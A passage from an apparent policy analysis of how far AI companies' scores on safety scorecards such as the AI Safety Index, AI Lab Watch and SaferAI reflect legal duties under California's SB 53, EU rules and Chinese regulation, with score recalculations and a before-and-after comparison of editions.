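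Some of these codes are close calls. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, including models that evade oversight. But it lets the developer choose the controls, so a strict reader might not count internal monitoring as required. The indicators on major incidents and on the whistleblowing track record mostly describe past events, many of them older than SB 53. A reader who thinks the law's duties to report incidents and not to retaliate match these indicators closely enough would code both as required. The number of required indicators ranges from six to nine, depending on these three decisions.

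User privacy shows why the fourth question matters, since an indicator isn't "required" just because a strict law covers the same subject. European data protection law regulates how Anthropic handles personal data, but the indicator measures whether a company trains on users' conversations by default and whether customers can run its models privately. The law doesn't clearly require a particular default for training, and it doesn't require companies to let customers run models privately.

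For military use, "no official request" is too weak a description, because the government pushed against the safeguard. According to the Future of Life Institute, in February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for a contract allowing "any lawful use" of its models. It insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk. It is therefore hard to credit anyone but Anthropic with keeping these two limits. That credit doesn't extend to the company's other military work, which the reviewers criticised.

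The codes also go out of date quickly. None of the seven indicators coded as required would have been coded that way on 3 June 2025, before the EU duties and SB 53 applied. Independent review of safety evaluations changed status within weeks of the cut-off, when Illinois's governor signed SB 315. From 2028, that law will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't tie payment to the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

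Even then, the law will only partly match the indicator. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has met its duties under the Act, while the indicator covers whether experts have checked the accuracy and quality of the developer's tests for dangerous abilities. No company in the Index had commissioned such a check by June 2026, so there would be a strong case for crediting Illinois if audits became common in 2028.

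### Dangerous capability evaluations: required

This indicator covers tests for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or deceiving people. Anthropic's flagship model in the July Index was Claude Opus 4.7, released in spring 2026. Both the EU duties and SB 53 applied to Anthropic by then. The European Commission couldn't yet enforce the EU duties, but California could already impose fines.

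The two laws ask for different things. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and the EU Code adds detail for companies that sign it. Signatories promise evaluations that are at least state of the art, include open-ended testing, and give valid and reproducible results. SB 53 is about reporting. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, or before then, it must publish summaries of:

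- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework;
- the results;
- how far outside evaluators took part;
- any other steps it took to follow the framework.

Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The indicator's content matches these duties, so its code is "required", but the laws explain only part of what Anthropic did. Neither law required the company to have nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Opus 4.7, or to test it on a 1,507-task benchmark for reproducing software vulnerabilities. Anthropic also ran controlled trials with human participants on Opus 4.6 but not on Opus 4.7, although SB 53 was in force for both releases. That suggests the trials were the company's choice, so it should get credit for running them and lose some for stopping.

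The code can vary by model as well as by company. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 is dated 17 November 2025, when California had passed SB 53 but the law had not taken effect. The tests for that model are therefore coded "enacted but not yet in force" under Californian law. The EU duties already applied to models on the European market.

The best code for DeepSeek under Chinese rules is "pledge made to a government". No binding national rule applies, but DeepSeek has signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of a research institute under China's industry ministry, which ask companies to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields. DeepSeek reported no such tests for its V4 model, so there is no published practice to credit to anyone.

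### Signing the EU Code of Practice: a voluntary way of meeting a duty

The Index lists this indicator under voluntary cooperation and describes the Code as non-binding guidelines. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties are binding, and a company that refuses to sign must show the AI Office that it meets them another way. The indicator therefore records how a company chose to comply, and a reader who treats a signature as proof of voluntary safety work gives the company too much credit.

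Signing the Code does involve some choice, since a signatory accepts terms more specific than the Act's. For example, it agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its models, unless a model is as safe as one already shown to be safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. It also agrees to give those evaluators enough time, information and access, including to model versions with the fewest safeguards. A signatory deserves a little credit for accepting closer scrutiny, and the drafters of the Code deserve credit for the terms.

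A yes or no also doesn't show how much a company signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai to sign. Meta is a large developer with users across Europe, so it would have the underlying duty even if it declined to sign. DeepSeek or Z.ai had the duty only if one of its models was on the EU market and large enough to count as a systemic risk.

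Signing the Code can change how a company's external testing is classified. For Anthropic, which signed, the testing is a "voluntary way of meeting a duty". It would be only a pledge for a company that hadn't signed but had joined the Seoul commitments, which include internal and external red-teaming. If both companies hired the same testers, the EU would have a stronger claim to some of the credit for Anthropic's testing.

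### G7 Hiroshima reporting: a pledge made to a government

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, invites AI developers to answer the same questions about how they manage risk. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the scheme and published a comparison of the answers in September 2025. The Index tracks whether each company submitted a report.

The G7 can't pass laws, so no company has a duty to report, and the first three questions don't yield a code. The code "no official request" would also be wrong, since governments set up the scheme and asked companies to use it. That leaves the fourth code, but it fits loosely, because a company may submit a report without ever having promised one.

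The governments deserve credit for the questions, and a company deserves credit for answering them, but the answers don't establish who deserves credit for the practices they describe. If a company reports that it has an incident response team, the report shows that the company claimed to have one by the submission date. The team might have existed for years, or the company might have set it up to meet a law. For attribution, a G7 report is most useful as a dated document to compare with later laws.

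The indicator also doesn't test all companies equally. China isn't a member of the G7, so DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai would be reporting to a scheme run by governments other than their own. A missing report from one of them is weaker evidence of reluctance than a missing report from an American company.

### The Seoul commitments: a pledge made to a government

Signing the Seoul commitments is the clearest example of a pledge. Companies promised governments that they would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and that it would be possible to assess whether a model had breached them. No law backed the promise in May 2024.

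By June 2026, SB 53 required large developers to publish a safety framework, but signing a promise to publish one was still voluntary. An American signatory that had a framework in 2026 was therefore obeying a law as well as keeping its promise. The Index covers the promise under Information Sharing and the framework under Safety Frameworks, and a reader should code the two separately.

The Seoul pledge can't be why Anthropic had a framework, since Anthropic published its first one before the pledge. It is a plausible cause of Meta's framework, but it hasn't led Mistral to publish one.

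Z.ai also signed at Seoul, under its earlier English name, Zhipu AI. The institute's grading sheet for Safety Frameworks doesn't mention this and instead lists the Chinese industry commitments for Z.ai, as it does for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Either document supports the same code, but a reader relying on the sheet would miss that Z.ai, like Mistral, had promised foreign governments a framework and failed to publish one. Some reviewers thought little of such signatures, and one dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

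### What the reviewers saw of the law

The Index's grading sheets list legal provisions next to many indicators. The sheet for dangerous capability evaluations, for example, quotes the EU Code and cites the relevant sections of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The institute says the list doesn't set grading thresholds or serve as an official rubric.

Under the grading rules, a reviewer could give full marks for a report that California required, or discount it because the company had no choice. The published grades don't show which the reviewer did, so readers can't tell how much of a grade is due to the law.

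The lists help with only part of the coding procedure. They name the jurisdictions, which helps with the first question, and quote provisions next to indicators, which helps with the fourth. They don't show which provisions apply to which company, because the same column of American and European rules appears beside all nine, including DeepSeek and Mistral. They also mix laws at different stages. When the reviewers received their sheets on 3 June, SB 53 was in force, New York had enacted the RAISE Act but it had not taken effect, and the Illinois measure was awaiting its governor's signature.

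Another gap is that, for the EU, the sheets mostly quote the Code, which binds only companies that choose to sign it, rather than the articles of the AI Act that make evaluation compulsory. A reviewer who reads that "signatories will" do something could easily conclude that the whole practice is optional. Readers who use the lists for attribution should also check the Act.

### When the law enforces a company's own text

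A conventional safety law specifies what a company must do. SB 53 mostly requires a company to write down what it will do and then holds the company to it. A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. The framework has to describe, among other things:

- the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards it applies;
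- how it governs the process internally;
- how it protects model weights.

It remains legally unclear what counts as a violation that the state can fine, as Stelling and colleagues note.

A developer might write that it will delay a release if a model reaches a certain score on a biology test. The developer chose the test, the score and the response, but California law required it to publish something about thresholds and penalizes it for ignoring what it wrote. If the developer later delays a release under this rule, the reader should credit the company for the rule and divide the credit for following it between the company and the law. The division depends on whether the company followed similar rules before January 2026.

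OpenAI, for example, last updated its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, about five months before California passed SB 53. The wording can't be a response to the final law, so OpenAI deserves the credit for it and the blame for its gaps. Since January 2026, though, following the framework has been compulsory, so the same wording now carries a legal risk that it didn't when OpenAI wrote it.

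This kind of law also gives companies a reason to be vague. The state can more easily enforce a promise to pause in defined circumstances than a statement that a company "may consider" pausing. SaferAI marks down hedged wording for a similar reason. SB 53 could therefore lead companies to publish more frameworks while discouraging firm commitments in them. Nobody has enough evidence yet to know how strong that effect is. If a commitment weakens after January 2026, legal caution is one possible explanation, along with competition.

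The law partly offsets this by making weaker commitments easier to notice. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Stelling and colleagues complained that without change logs and justifications, outsiders can't easily distinguish sensible revisions from weaker commitments. If companies now explain their revisions, California deserves the credit, but the explanations will still give readers better evidence for judging the other indicators.

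### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic makes the comparison between voluntary and compulsory text unusually easy because it keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy alongside the Frontier Compliance Framework. The institute put both in front of its reviewers:

| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Version in the July Index | 3.2, April 2026 | March 2026 |
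| Harm it is concerned with | The most extreme, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | More than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in financial damage |
| Risks with thresholds | Known and novel chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; high-stakes sabotage; automated research and development | Cyber offence; the same classes of weapons; harmful manipulation; sabotage and loss of control |
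| Publication of risk reports | Every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model | Not part of the comparison |

The newer document's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion closely follow SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic calls them the "statutory thresholds". The document's four kinds of risk are the four that signatories to the EU Code must always consider. Lawmakers and the drafters of the Code therefore deserve most of the credit for the document's scope, though Anthropic chose how to define the two danger levels for each kind of risk.

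The older policy leaves out thresholds for cyberattacks and manipulation. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 for both, and reported that its scaling policy required no decision on cyber risk. The compliance document shows that the cyber tests also had a legal purpose, though a reader who looked only at the policy might think they were entirely voluntary. To find out whether the law caused the tests, the reader would need to check whether Anthropic ran similar ones on models released before August 2025.

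SaferAI's decision to score the Responsible Scaling Policy rather than the less comprehensive compliance document also helps with attribution. Anthropic's 34% mostly reflects a policy the company developed before any law required one, so the company deserves more credit for it than for the compliance document. But the score is little help in judging what SB 53 or EU law added, so a change in it isn't evidence that either law worked or failed.

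### Chinese companies and Chinese law

The institute gives its reviewers a separate account of Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies by voluntary promises alone. Chinese firms often follow draft rules and government standards before these have legal force. The account describes five kinds of official instrument, which fit the five codes imperfectly:

| Chinese instrument | Example | Closest code |
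|---|---|---|
| National laws and ministry rules | Filing of algorithms and security assessments before release | Required |
| Local regulations | Shenzhen's rule on assessing high-risk applications | Required, but only for companies within the city's reach |
| Recommended national standards | A 2025 standard on the security of generative AI services | Voluntary way of meeting a duty |
| Drafts | A Shanghai draft on testing models for dangerous abilities | None, so note the draft beside the code |
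| Policy guidance | The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Pledge, if the company signed matching commitments |

Companies that break national rules risk fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend their services. The recommended standards carry no penalties. But regulators use the 2025 security standard to judge whether a company has met its binding duty to assess its service, so ignoring it is risky. In this respect the standard works much like the EU Code. An American reader who saw the word "recommended" and coded the practice as unprompted would give the company too much credit.

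A local rule may not cover every company being scored. Shenzhen requires assessments of high-risk applications before use, but Z.ai is in Beijing, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Zhejiang province. The institute concludes that the rule doesn't apply to their models.

This account is the background to the institute's remark that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation. The grades support the remark only in some categories. Regulation can't explain much about the Risk Assessment grades, since China has no binding national rule on frontier risks. It explains the Current Harms grades better, since Chinese law requires labels on AI-generated content, protects users' data and regulates what models must refuse to do.

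But the same national law applies to all three companies, and their results in that domain differ. On one of the two Stanford safety benchmarks, Alibaba's model scored 0.98 out of 1, the highest of the eight companies with results, while Z.ai's scored 0.81 and DeepSeek's 0.80. On the other, which tests whether models refuse prohibited requests, Z.ai led with 0.94, ahead of Alibaba at 0.86 and DeepSeek at 0.78. Regulation may have set a minimum for all three, but it can't account for the differences, which probably come from the companies' own training and testing.

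A legal duty doesn't guarantee that a company follows the practice either. China's National Cyber Security Information Centre named Z.ai's chatbot for collecting more information than users had authorised, even though the rules on generative AI prohibit unnecessary collection. Coding user data protection as "required" for Z.ai would be correct, but it would not justify crediting the regulator with a working safeguard.

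In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices that domestic law required, such as content labelling and incident reporting. In July 2026, however, it cited the same legal environment as a reason not to credit the companies with leadership. Both statements can be true, because a compulsory practice can protect the public without reflecting well on the company.

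The institute also did not attach a similar remark to American companies, although SB 53 required several of the practices in the Safety Frameworks domain by then. A fair comparison would discount legally required practices for both groups. Anthropic would lose little credit in areas such as technical research, where no law required it to act. It would lose more for having a published framework in 2026, unless the reader also counted the one it had in 2023.

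### A precedent in digital rights

Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme that began at the American think tank New America, faced the same problem with internet and telecoms firms. Since 2015 it has scored them on how their published policies affect users' privacy and freedom of expression. It measured companies from very different legal systems against common indicators. Its reports on individual companies described the laws that might affect each one, so readers could see a low score together with the legal reason for it. Chinese secrecy laws, for instance, can stop a company from disclosing government requests for user data.

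That approach was designed mainly to explain what companies couldn't do, but attributing a practice also requires knowing what they had to do. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in May 2018, between the programme's 2018 and 2019 editions, and gave people in Europe the right to obtain a copy of their personal data. If a European telecoms firm first explained that right to its customers in time for the 2019 edition, the law is the obvious explanation. If an American company offered the same right to users in countries with no such law, it went further than the GDPR required and deserves credit for doing so.

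The AI Safety Index could combine the two kinds of record with little extra research, because its sheets already list the provisions for many indicators. It could add a line under each company's evidence stating whether the provision covered that company and when the duty began, so that readers could check the codes.

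## Recalculating scores without the legally required items

A reader could use the legal codes as a shortcut by deleting every item the law requires, recalculating the score, and treating what remains as the company's own contribution. AI Lab Watch and SaferAI both publish enough numbers to try this, but the result depends heavily on which items the reader deletes.

### AI Lab Watch without two categories

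SB 53's reporting duties concern assessments of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. The closest categories on AI Lab Watch are risk assessment, with 27% of the weight, and risk information sharing, with 8%. Deleting both leaves 65%. For Anthropic, in the table of July 2025, the steps are:

1. Start with the score before rounding, which is 27.47 points out of 100.
2. Subtract 11.88 points for risk assessment and 2.80 for risk information sharing, which leaves 12.79.
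3. Divide by the remaining weight: 12.79 ÷ 0.65 = 19.7, or about 20%.

The same steps give these results for all seven companies:

| Company | Points out of 100 | Points in the two categories | Points left, out of 65 | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27.47 | 14.68 | 12.79 | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 21.03 | 8.87 | 12.16 | 19% |
| OpenAI | 17.40 | 11.20 | 6.20 | 10% |
| Meta | 4.61 | 0.27 | 4.34 | 7% |
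| xAI | 2.93 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 1% |
| Microsoft | 2.85 | 0.27 | 2.58 | 4% |
| DeepSeek | 1.54 | 0.00 | 1.54 | 2% |

Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks from six percentage points to about one. OpenAI loses almost two-thirds of its points. Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek score higher because they had earned almost no points in the deleted categories.

The two categories do not match the law well. Stein-Perlman's risk assessment category also covers uplift experiments and preparation for checking how models would behave in high-stakes situations, and SB 53 requires neither. Companies must send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Because these reports are exempt from the state's public records act, filing them would add little to a score based on public information.

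The calculation also keeps categories that the law does cover. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* shows that a framework must cover the security of model weights and the risks of internal use, which are close to Stein-Perlman's categories for extreme security and scheming. If a reader deletes these two categories as well, only 32% of the weight remains, and Anthropic scores 37%, Google DeepMind 31% and OpenAI 18%. Anthropic's rescaled score nearly doubles, from 20% to 37%, because the reader counted more of its work as legally required. A rescaled score measures how well a company did on the remaining items, so it can't measure how much the company contributed.

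### SaferAI without one dimension

SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, so a score without one of them is the average of the other three. Governance is an obvious candidate for removal because SB 53 requires developers to describe the internal governance practices that ensure they follow their frameworks. Without it, Anthropic's score falls from 34% to (26 + 21 + 41) ÷ 3 = 29%, while OpenAI's stays at (32 + 28 + 38) ÷ 3 = 33%, which puts OpenAI in first place.

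But SB 53 touches the other dimensions too, and a reader could delete any of them on similar grounds:

| Dimension deleted | Nearest duties in SB 53 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Cover the catastrophic risks that the law defines; use third parties to assess them | 37% | 34% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Define thresholds for dangerous abilities | 39% | 35% |
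| Risk treatment | Apply mitigations; secure unreleased model weights | 32% | 32% |
| Risk governance | Review assessments before deployment; set up internal governance | 29% | 33% |

Anthropic's recalculated score ranges from 29% to 39% depending on how the legally required items are removed, and the ranking changes too. The law covers at least part of every dimension, so deleting whole dimensions would leave nothing to average. The only defensible method is to go through the criteria one at a time.

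### Trying one criterion

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) lists SaferAI's weights and marks for five companies as of July 2025. Criterion 4.1.3 covers whether a company has defined protocols for go/no-go decisions. It matches SB 53 fairly well, since the law requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model.

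The criterion is a quarter of the decision-making group. That group is a quarter of governance, which is a quarter of the overall score, so the criterion counts for 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.56% of the total. Anthropic's mark of 75% added 1.17 points to its overall score, which was 35% that month. Without the criterion, its score would be (35 − 1.17) ÷ 0.9844 = 34.4%. OpenAI, with a mark of 50%, would fall from 33% to 32.7%. xAI had only 10% on this criterion, so its overall score would rise from 18% to 18.1%.

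Even this small deletion probably overstates the law's effect. A developer could satisfy SB 53 with a sentence promising that executives will review test results before each release. SaferAI might score that sentence at 10% or 25%. At 25%, the law could account for at most a third of Anthropic's mark, or 0.39 points, and the other 0.78 would come from detail that the law didn't require.

Other criteria match the law less closely. Criterion 1.1.1 measures how well a company covers the risks described in the research literature. Under the weights in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification*, it counts for 5% of the overall score, more than three times as much as the go/no-go criterion. SB 53 defines three kinds of catastrophic risk: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model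 evading control. It leaves out harmful manipulation, which SaferAI also looks for. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 50% on this criterion, and a reader would have to decide how much of that came from covering the three kinds of risk in the statute.

SB 53 doesn't require some of the scored criteria at all. It requires developers to define thresholds for dangerous abilities, but not to state how much risk they would accept. Risk tolerance makes up 35% of the risk analysis dimension in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), or 8.75% of the overall score. xAI's draft framework scored 57% on risk tolerance, which contributed about 5 of its 18 points. Deleting the whole dimension because SB 53 requires thresholds would remove those 5 points, even though xAI earned them for something the law doesn't require.

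A full recalculation would repeat this exercise for all 65 criteria, and reasonable people would disagree about many of them. This approach is still better than deleting a dimension, because each disagreement would be about a particular passage and a particular duty.

### Why the AI Safety Index can't be recalculated

Removing an item from an average requires knowing the item's weight and score. The Future of Life Institute has neither for its indicators, because its reviewers graded whole domains.

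Assuming equal weights isn't enough to recalculate a score without the legally required items. Anthropic's C+ for Risk Assessment in July 2026 is worth at least 2.3, and only one of the domain's six indicators, dangerous capability evaluations, was coded as required. Suppose the domain average was exactly 2.3. If reviewers thought the evaluations deserved an A, the other five indicators would average (6 × 2.3 − 4.0) ÷ 5 = 1.96. If they thought the evaluations deserved an F, the other five would average 2.76. The five indicators that weren't required could therefore average anything from a C- to a B-, and the real weights are unknown.

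A reader could delete a whole domain, such as Safety Frameworks, and average the rest, but this would repeat the mistake of deleting SaferAI's governance dimension. Only the reviewers could do better, by regrading each domain without the legally required indicators.

### Why the remainder isn't the company's share

Even if a reader matched every item to the law perfectly, the remaining score would still be wrong, because the calculation assumes that a company did the required things only because the law required them.

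This assumption cannot hold for SB 53 in the July 2025 scores, because Governor Gavin Newsom did not sign the law until 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Deducting 14.68 points from Stein-Perlman's score for Anthropic because of SB 53 would credit California with work that Anthropic had already done.

In *California SB 53* (2025), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, legislators acknowledged that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of creating, using and publishing frameworks. They also found that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. California can therefore claim some credit for making later reports more uniform, and probably more for a company that had published little than for one that had published a lot.

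Anthropic writes that its 2023 policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. METR makes a competing claim to that influence, but by both accounts the frameworks began well before SB 53. Anthropic also activated a stricter tier of safeguards, called ASL-3, for relevant models in May 2025, four months before Newsom signed the bill. Deleting SaferAI's criteria on safeguards would credit the law with a decision Anthropic made before the law existed.

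Keeping the items has the opposite problem, because companies can act on a law before it applies. SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025, so developers had months to read it. They had more reason to prepare for the EU duties due that August. A company that expanded its testing that spring might have done so for safety, to prepare for the EU duties, or both.

xAI's final framework of August 2025 shows how hard this is to settle. Its limit for economic damage, $1 billion, is the same as SB 53's. xAI might have taken the number from the bill, or the company and the legislators might both have picked a round number. The two limits for deaths differ, with more than a hundred at xAI and more than fifty in the law, which makes direct copying less likely. A reader would need to compare the bill as it stood that summer with xAI's drafts. Deleting or keeping the item would only hide the question.

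### Using the two figures as bounds

The two scores are still useful as limits. Keeping every point assumes that the law caused none of the required practices, and deleting the required items assumes that it caused all of them, so the company's contribution should be somewhere between the two.

The limits have to be in points, not rescaled percentages. Anthropic's 27% and 20% look like a range, but the same method would give Meta an upper limit of 5% and a lower limit of 7%. These are the ranges in points:

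| Scorecard and items deleted | Company | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch, risk assessment and information sharing | Anthropic | 12.8 | 27.5 |
| | Google DeepMind | 12.2 | 21.0 |
| | OpenAI | 6.2 | 17.4 |
| | Meta | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| SaferAI, governance | Anthropic | 22.0 | 34.3 |
| | OpenAI | 24.5 | 33.3 |

The ranges for the three leading companies on AI Lab Watch overlap, so we can't tell from the scores which of them contributed most on its own initiative. The same is true of Anthropic and OpenAI in SaferAI's ratings. But Google DeepMind's lower limit is more than twice Meta's upper limit, so Google DeepMind ranks higher even if the law caused everything it did in the two deleted categories and nothing Meta did. OpenAI's lower limit is also above Meta's upper limit, but only by 1.6 points, and a few different judgement calls by Stein-Perlman could erase that gap.

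Using the law as it stood on the date of the score can narrow a range. For July 2025, SB 53 does not justify deleting any items, but European law does, because the EU's duties to evaluate the largest models and report serious incidents were weeks from taking effect. Anthropic's lower limit therefore stays at 12.8, but only European law justifies it. That limit is probably too low, since Anthropic had committed in 2023 to testing for dangerous abilities.

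The lower limit is too high if someone else helped produce the remaining items. For example, SaferAI and METR helped G42 with its framework, so deleting the legally required items would still leave G42 with credit that it should share. A pledge to governments also makes the limit too high, because the items it influenced stay in the score.

The upper limit is too low if a company does good work that it never publishes. It can also be too low if the law led a developer to replace a firm promise with vaguer wording, which lowered its score. Removing items from the current score can't correct for that, so a reader would have to go back to the earlier version of the promise.

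## Comparing editions from before and after a law

The AI Safety Index has editions from before and after SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect on 1 January 2026. Evidence collection ended on 8 November 2025 for the December 2025 edition and on 3 June 2026 for the July 2026 edition. The law should bind the American companies but not the Chinese ones, so a reader might compare how the two groups' scores changed and attribute the difference to the law.

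Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the group that the law covers and subtracts the change in a group that it doesn't cover. The second change is an estimate of how much the covered group would have changed without the law, so the result is reliable only if both groups would otherwise have changed by about the same amount.

### Which companies the law covers

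SB 53's main duties apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The calculation below treats Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as covered, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as not covered. It leaves out Mistral, which has no December score.

Google and Meta clearly meet the revenue test. xAI is less certain, but the law counts affiliates' revenue, and xAI bought the social network X in 2025. The computing test is harder to check because companies seldom publish how much computing they use. Meta is the least certain to meet that test, since the Future of Life Institute wrote in December that Meta had no model at the highest level of capability.

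The law may cover Alibaba. The company earns far more than $500 million a year, so it falls outside the law only if it has not trained a large enough model or if California has no jurisdiction over it.

### The calculation

| Company | Covered? | Overall, December | Overall, July | Change | Safety Frameworks, December | Safety Frameworks, July | Change in grade points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
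| Anthropic | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | C+ | B- | +0.4 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | C+ | C+ | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C+ | C | −0.3 |
| Meta | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D+ | C- | +0.4 |
| xAI | Yes | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | D+ | D | −0.3 |
| **Average** | Yes | 1.87 | 1.78 | −0.08 | 1.90 | 1.94 | +0.04 |
| Z.ai | No | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D- | D- | 0 |
| DeepSeek | No | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | F | F | 0 |
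| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | F | D- | +0.7 |
| **Average** | No | 1.04 | 0.74 | −0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 | +0.23 |

The covered companies' overall scores fell by 0.08 on average, and the other companies' scores fell by 0.30. The difference, −0.08 − (−0.30) = +0.22, looks like a gain from the law. It is a little less than one step on the letter scale, such as from a C to a C+.

Safety Frameworks is the domain closest to what SB 53 requires, so any gain from the law should be clearest there. The July edition gives only letter grades for each domain, so the calculation converts them to grade points. The covered companies gained 0.04 points and the others gained 0.23. The difference is 0.04 − 0.23 = −0.19, which looks like a negative effect of the law.

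Both results depend on one or two companies:

| Companies in the calculation | Overall | Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | +0.22 | −0.19 |
| Without xAI | +0.33 | −0.11 |
| Without DeepSeek | +0.09 | −0.31 |
| Without xAI and DeepSeek | +0.20 | −0.23 |
| Alibaba Cloud counted as covered | +0.31 | +0.15 |

Dropping DeepSeek removes more than half of the overall gain. Moving Alibaba from one group to the other turns the loss on frameworks into a gain. Alibaba had no published framework in either edition, but its grade rose from F to D-, and reviewers mentioned its dedicated safety team.

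### What rounding does to the frameworks result

The December edition published domain scores to two decimal places as well as letter grades. The scores confirm that the institute rounded down, at least in that edition. Anthropic's 2.65 for frameworks became a C+, though it is much closer to a B- (2.7), and every other domain score follows the same rule.

Converting letters back into points exaggerates some changes. Alibaba's December score for frameworks was 0.55, not 0, because reviewers gave it some credit even though it had no framework. If the institute also rounded down in July, Alibaba's D- covers scores from 0.7 to just under 1.0. Its gain was then between 0.15 and 0.45, not the 0.7 calculated from the letters.

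Doing the same for all eight companies gives a range for the law's apparent effect on frameworks. The covered companies averaged 2.15 in December and between 1.94 and 2.26 in July. The others averaged 0.66 in December and between 0.47 and 0.90 in July. The apparent effect therefore lies between a loss of 0.45 and a gain of 0.30, so the published letters don't show whether it was positive or negative.

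### Why neither number measures the law's effect

Eight companies are too few to tell whether the law had an effect. There are 56 ways to pick five of the eight and call them "covered". Six of those choices produce an overall gain of 0.22 or more, and 17 produce a frameworks loss of 0.19 or more, so ordinary changes in the companies' scores could easily produce either number without any law.

The overall gain also comes from the wrong place. Using the letter grades for each domain, the groups changed as follows:

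| Domain | Covered companies | Other companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | −0.28 | −1.10 | +0.82 |
| Current Harms | +0.02 | +0.17 | −0.15 |
| Safety Frameworks | +0.04 | +0.23 | −0.19 |
| Existential Safety | +0.12 | 0.00 | +0.12 |
| Governance & Accountability | −0.14 | −0.87 | +0.73 |
| Information Sharing | −0.08 | −0.67 | +0.59 |

In the three domains that account for the gain, the American companies got worse grades on average. They look better only because the Chinese companies' grades fell much further. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, yet Anthropic and OpenAI both dropped from a B to a C+ in Risk Assessment after the law took effect.

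The Chinese companies' grades may have fallen more because the grading changed than because the companies did. In December, the institute wrote that Z.ai and DeepSeek disclosed no whistleblowing policy, and each got a D for governance. In July, neither had a published policy, and each got an F. If reviewers had become equally strict with everyone, subtracting one group's change from the other's would cancel the effect. But strictness about missing documents mostly hurts companies that publish little, such as those in the comparison group.

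The panel also changed. Two of December's eight reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, are not on the July panel, and Robert Trager joined, though the Future of Life Institute describes the panel as largely unchanged. December's framework scores are consistent only with six or eight graders. If there were six, replacing one of them with someone who graded the covered companies a full letter lower and the other companies the same would cut the covered group's average by about 0.17, which is most of the apparent loss of 0.19.

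The two new indicators, on major incidents and military use, are both in Current Harms. That domain moved slightly against the covered companies, so the new indicators probably don't explain the overall gain and may have hidden part of it. Reviewers also assessed different models in each edition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in December and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in July, so a grade could change because one release came with a better system card than another.

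One change in the grading method coincided with the law. In December, the grading sheets showed the indicators beside passages from the EU Code of Practice. In July, they added SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Reviewers who had just read a legal requirement might have expected more from the companies it covers, so the law could have lowered grades even if no company changed its behaviour.

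The "before" edition isn't free of the law's influence either. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, almost six weeks before the December evidence closed. Companies had been able to read its duties on large developers since July, when legislators added them to what had been a statement of intent. Any early improvements are already in the December scores, so the calculation misses them. The problem is different for OpenAI, which last updated its framework in April 2025. Reviewers graded the same text in both editions, so SB 53 could not have changed the wording between them.

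The comparison group also faced new regulation. China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 and issued rules on human-like AI services in 2026. The EU's duties applied to American companies' models in Europe at the time of both editions. At best, the subtraction compares companies under Californian and European law with companies under changing Chinese law.

Adding a third edition, from July 2025, would help only a little. It could show whether the two groups were already moving apart before SB 53, but the institute changed its method after that edition too. It dropped two indicators based on one-off robustness tests, adopted benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, and added three indicators on voluntary commitments. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined the panel at the same time.

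### Two other series that moved with their method

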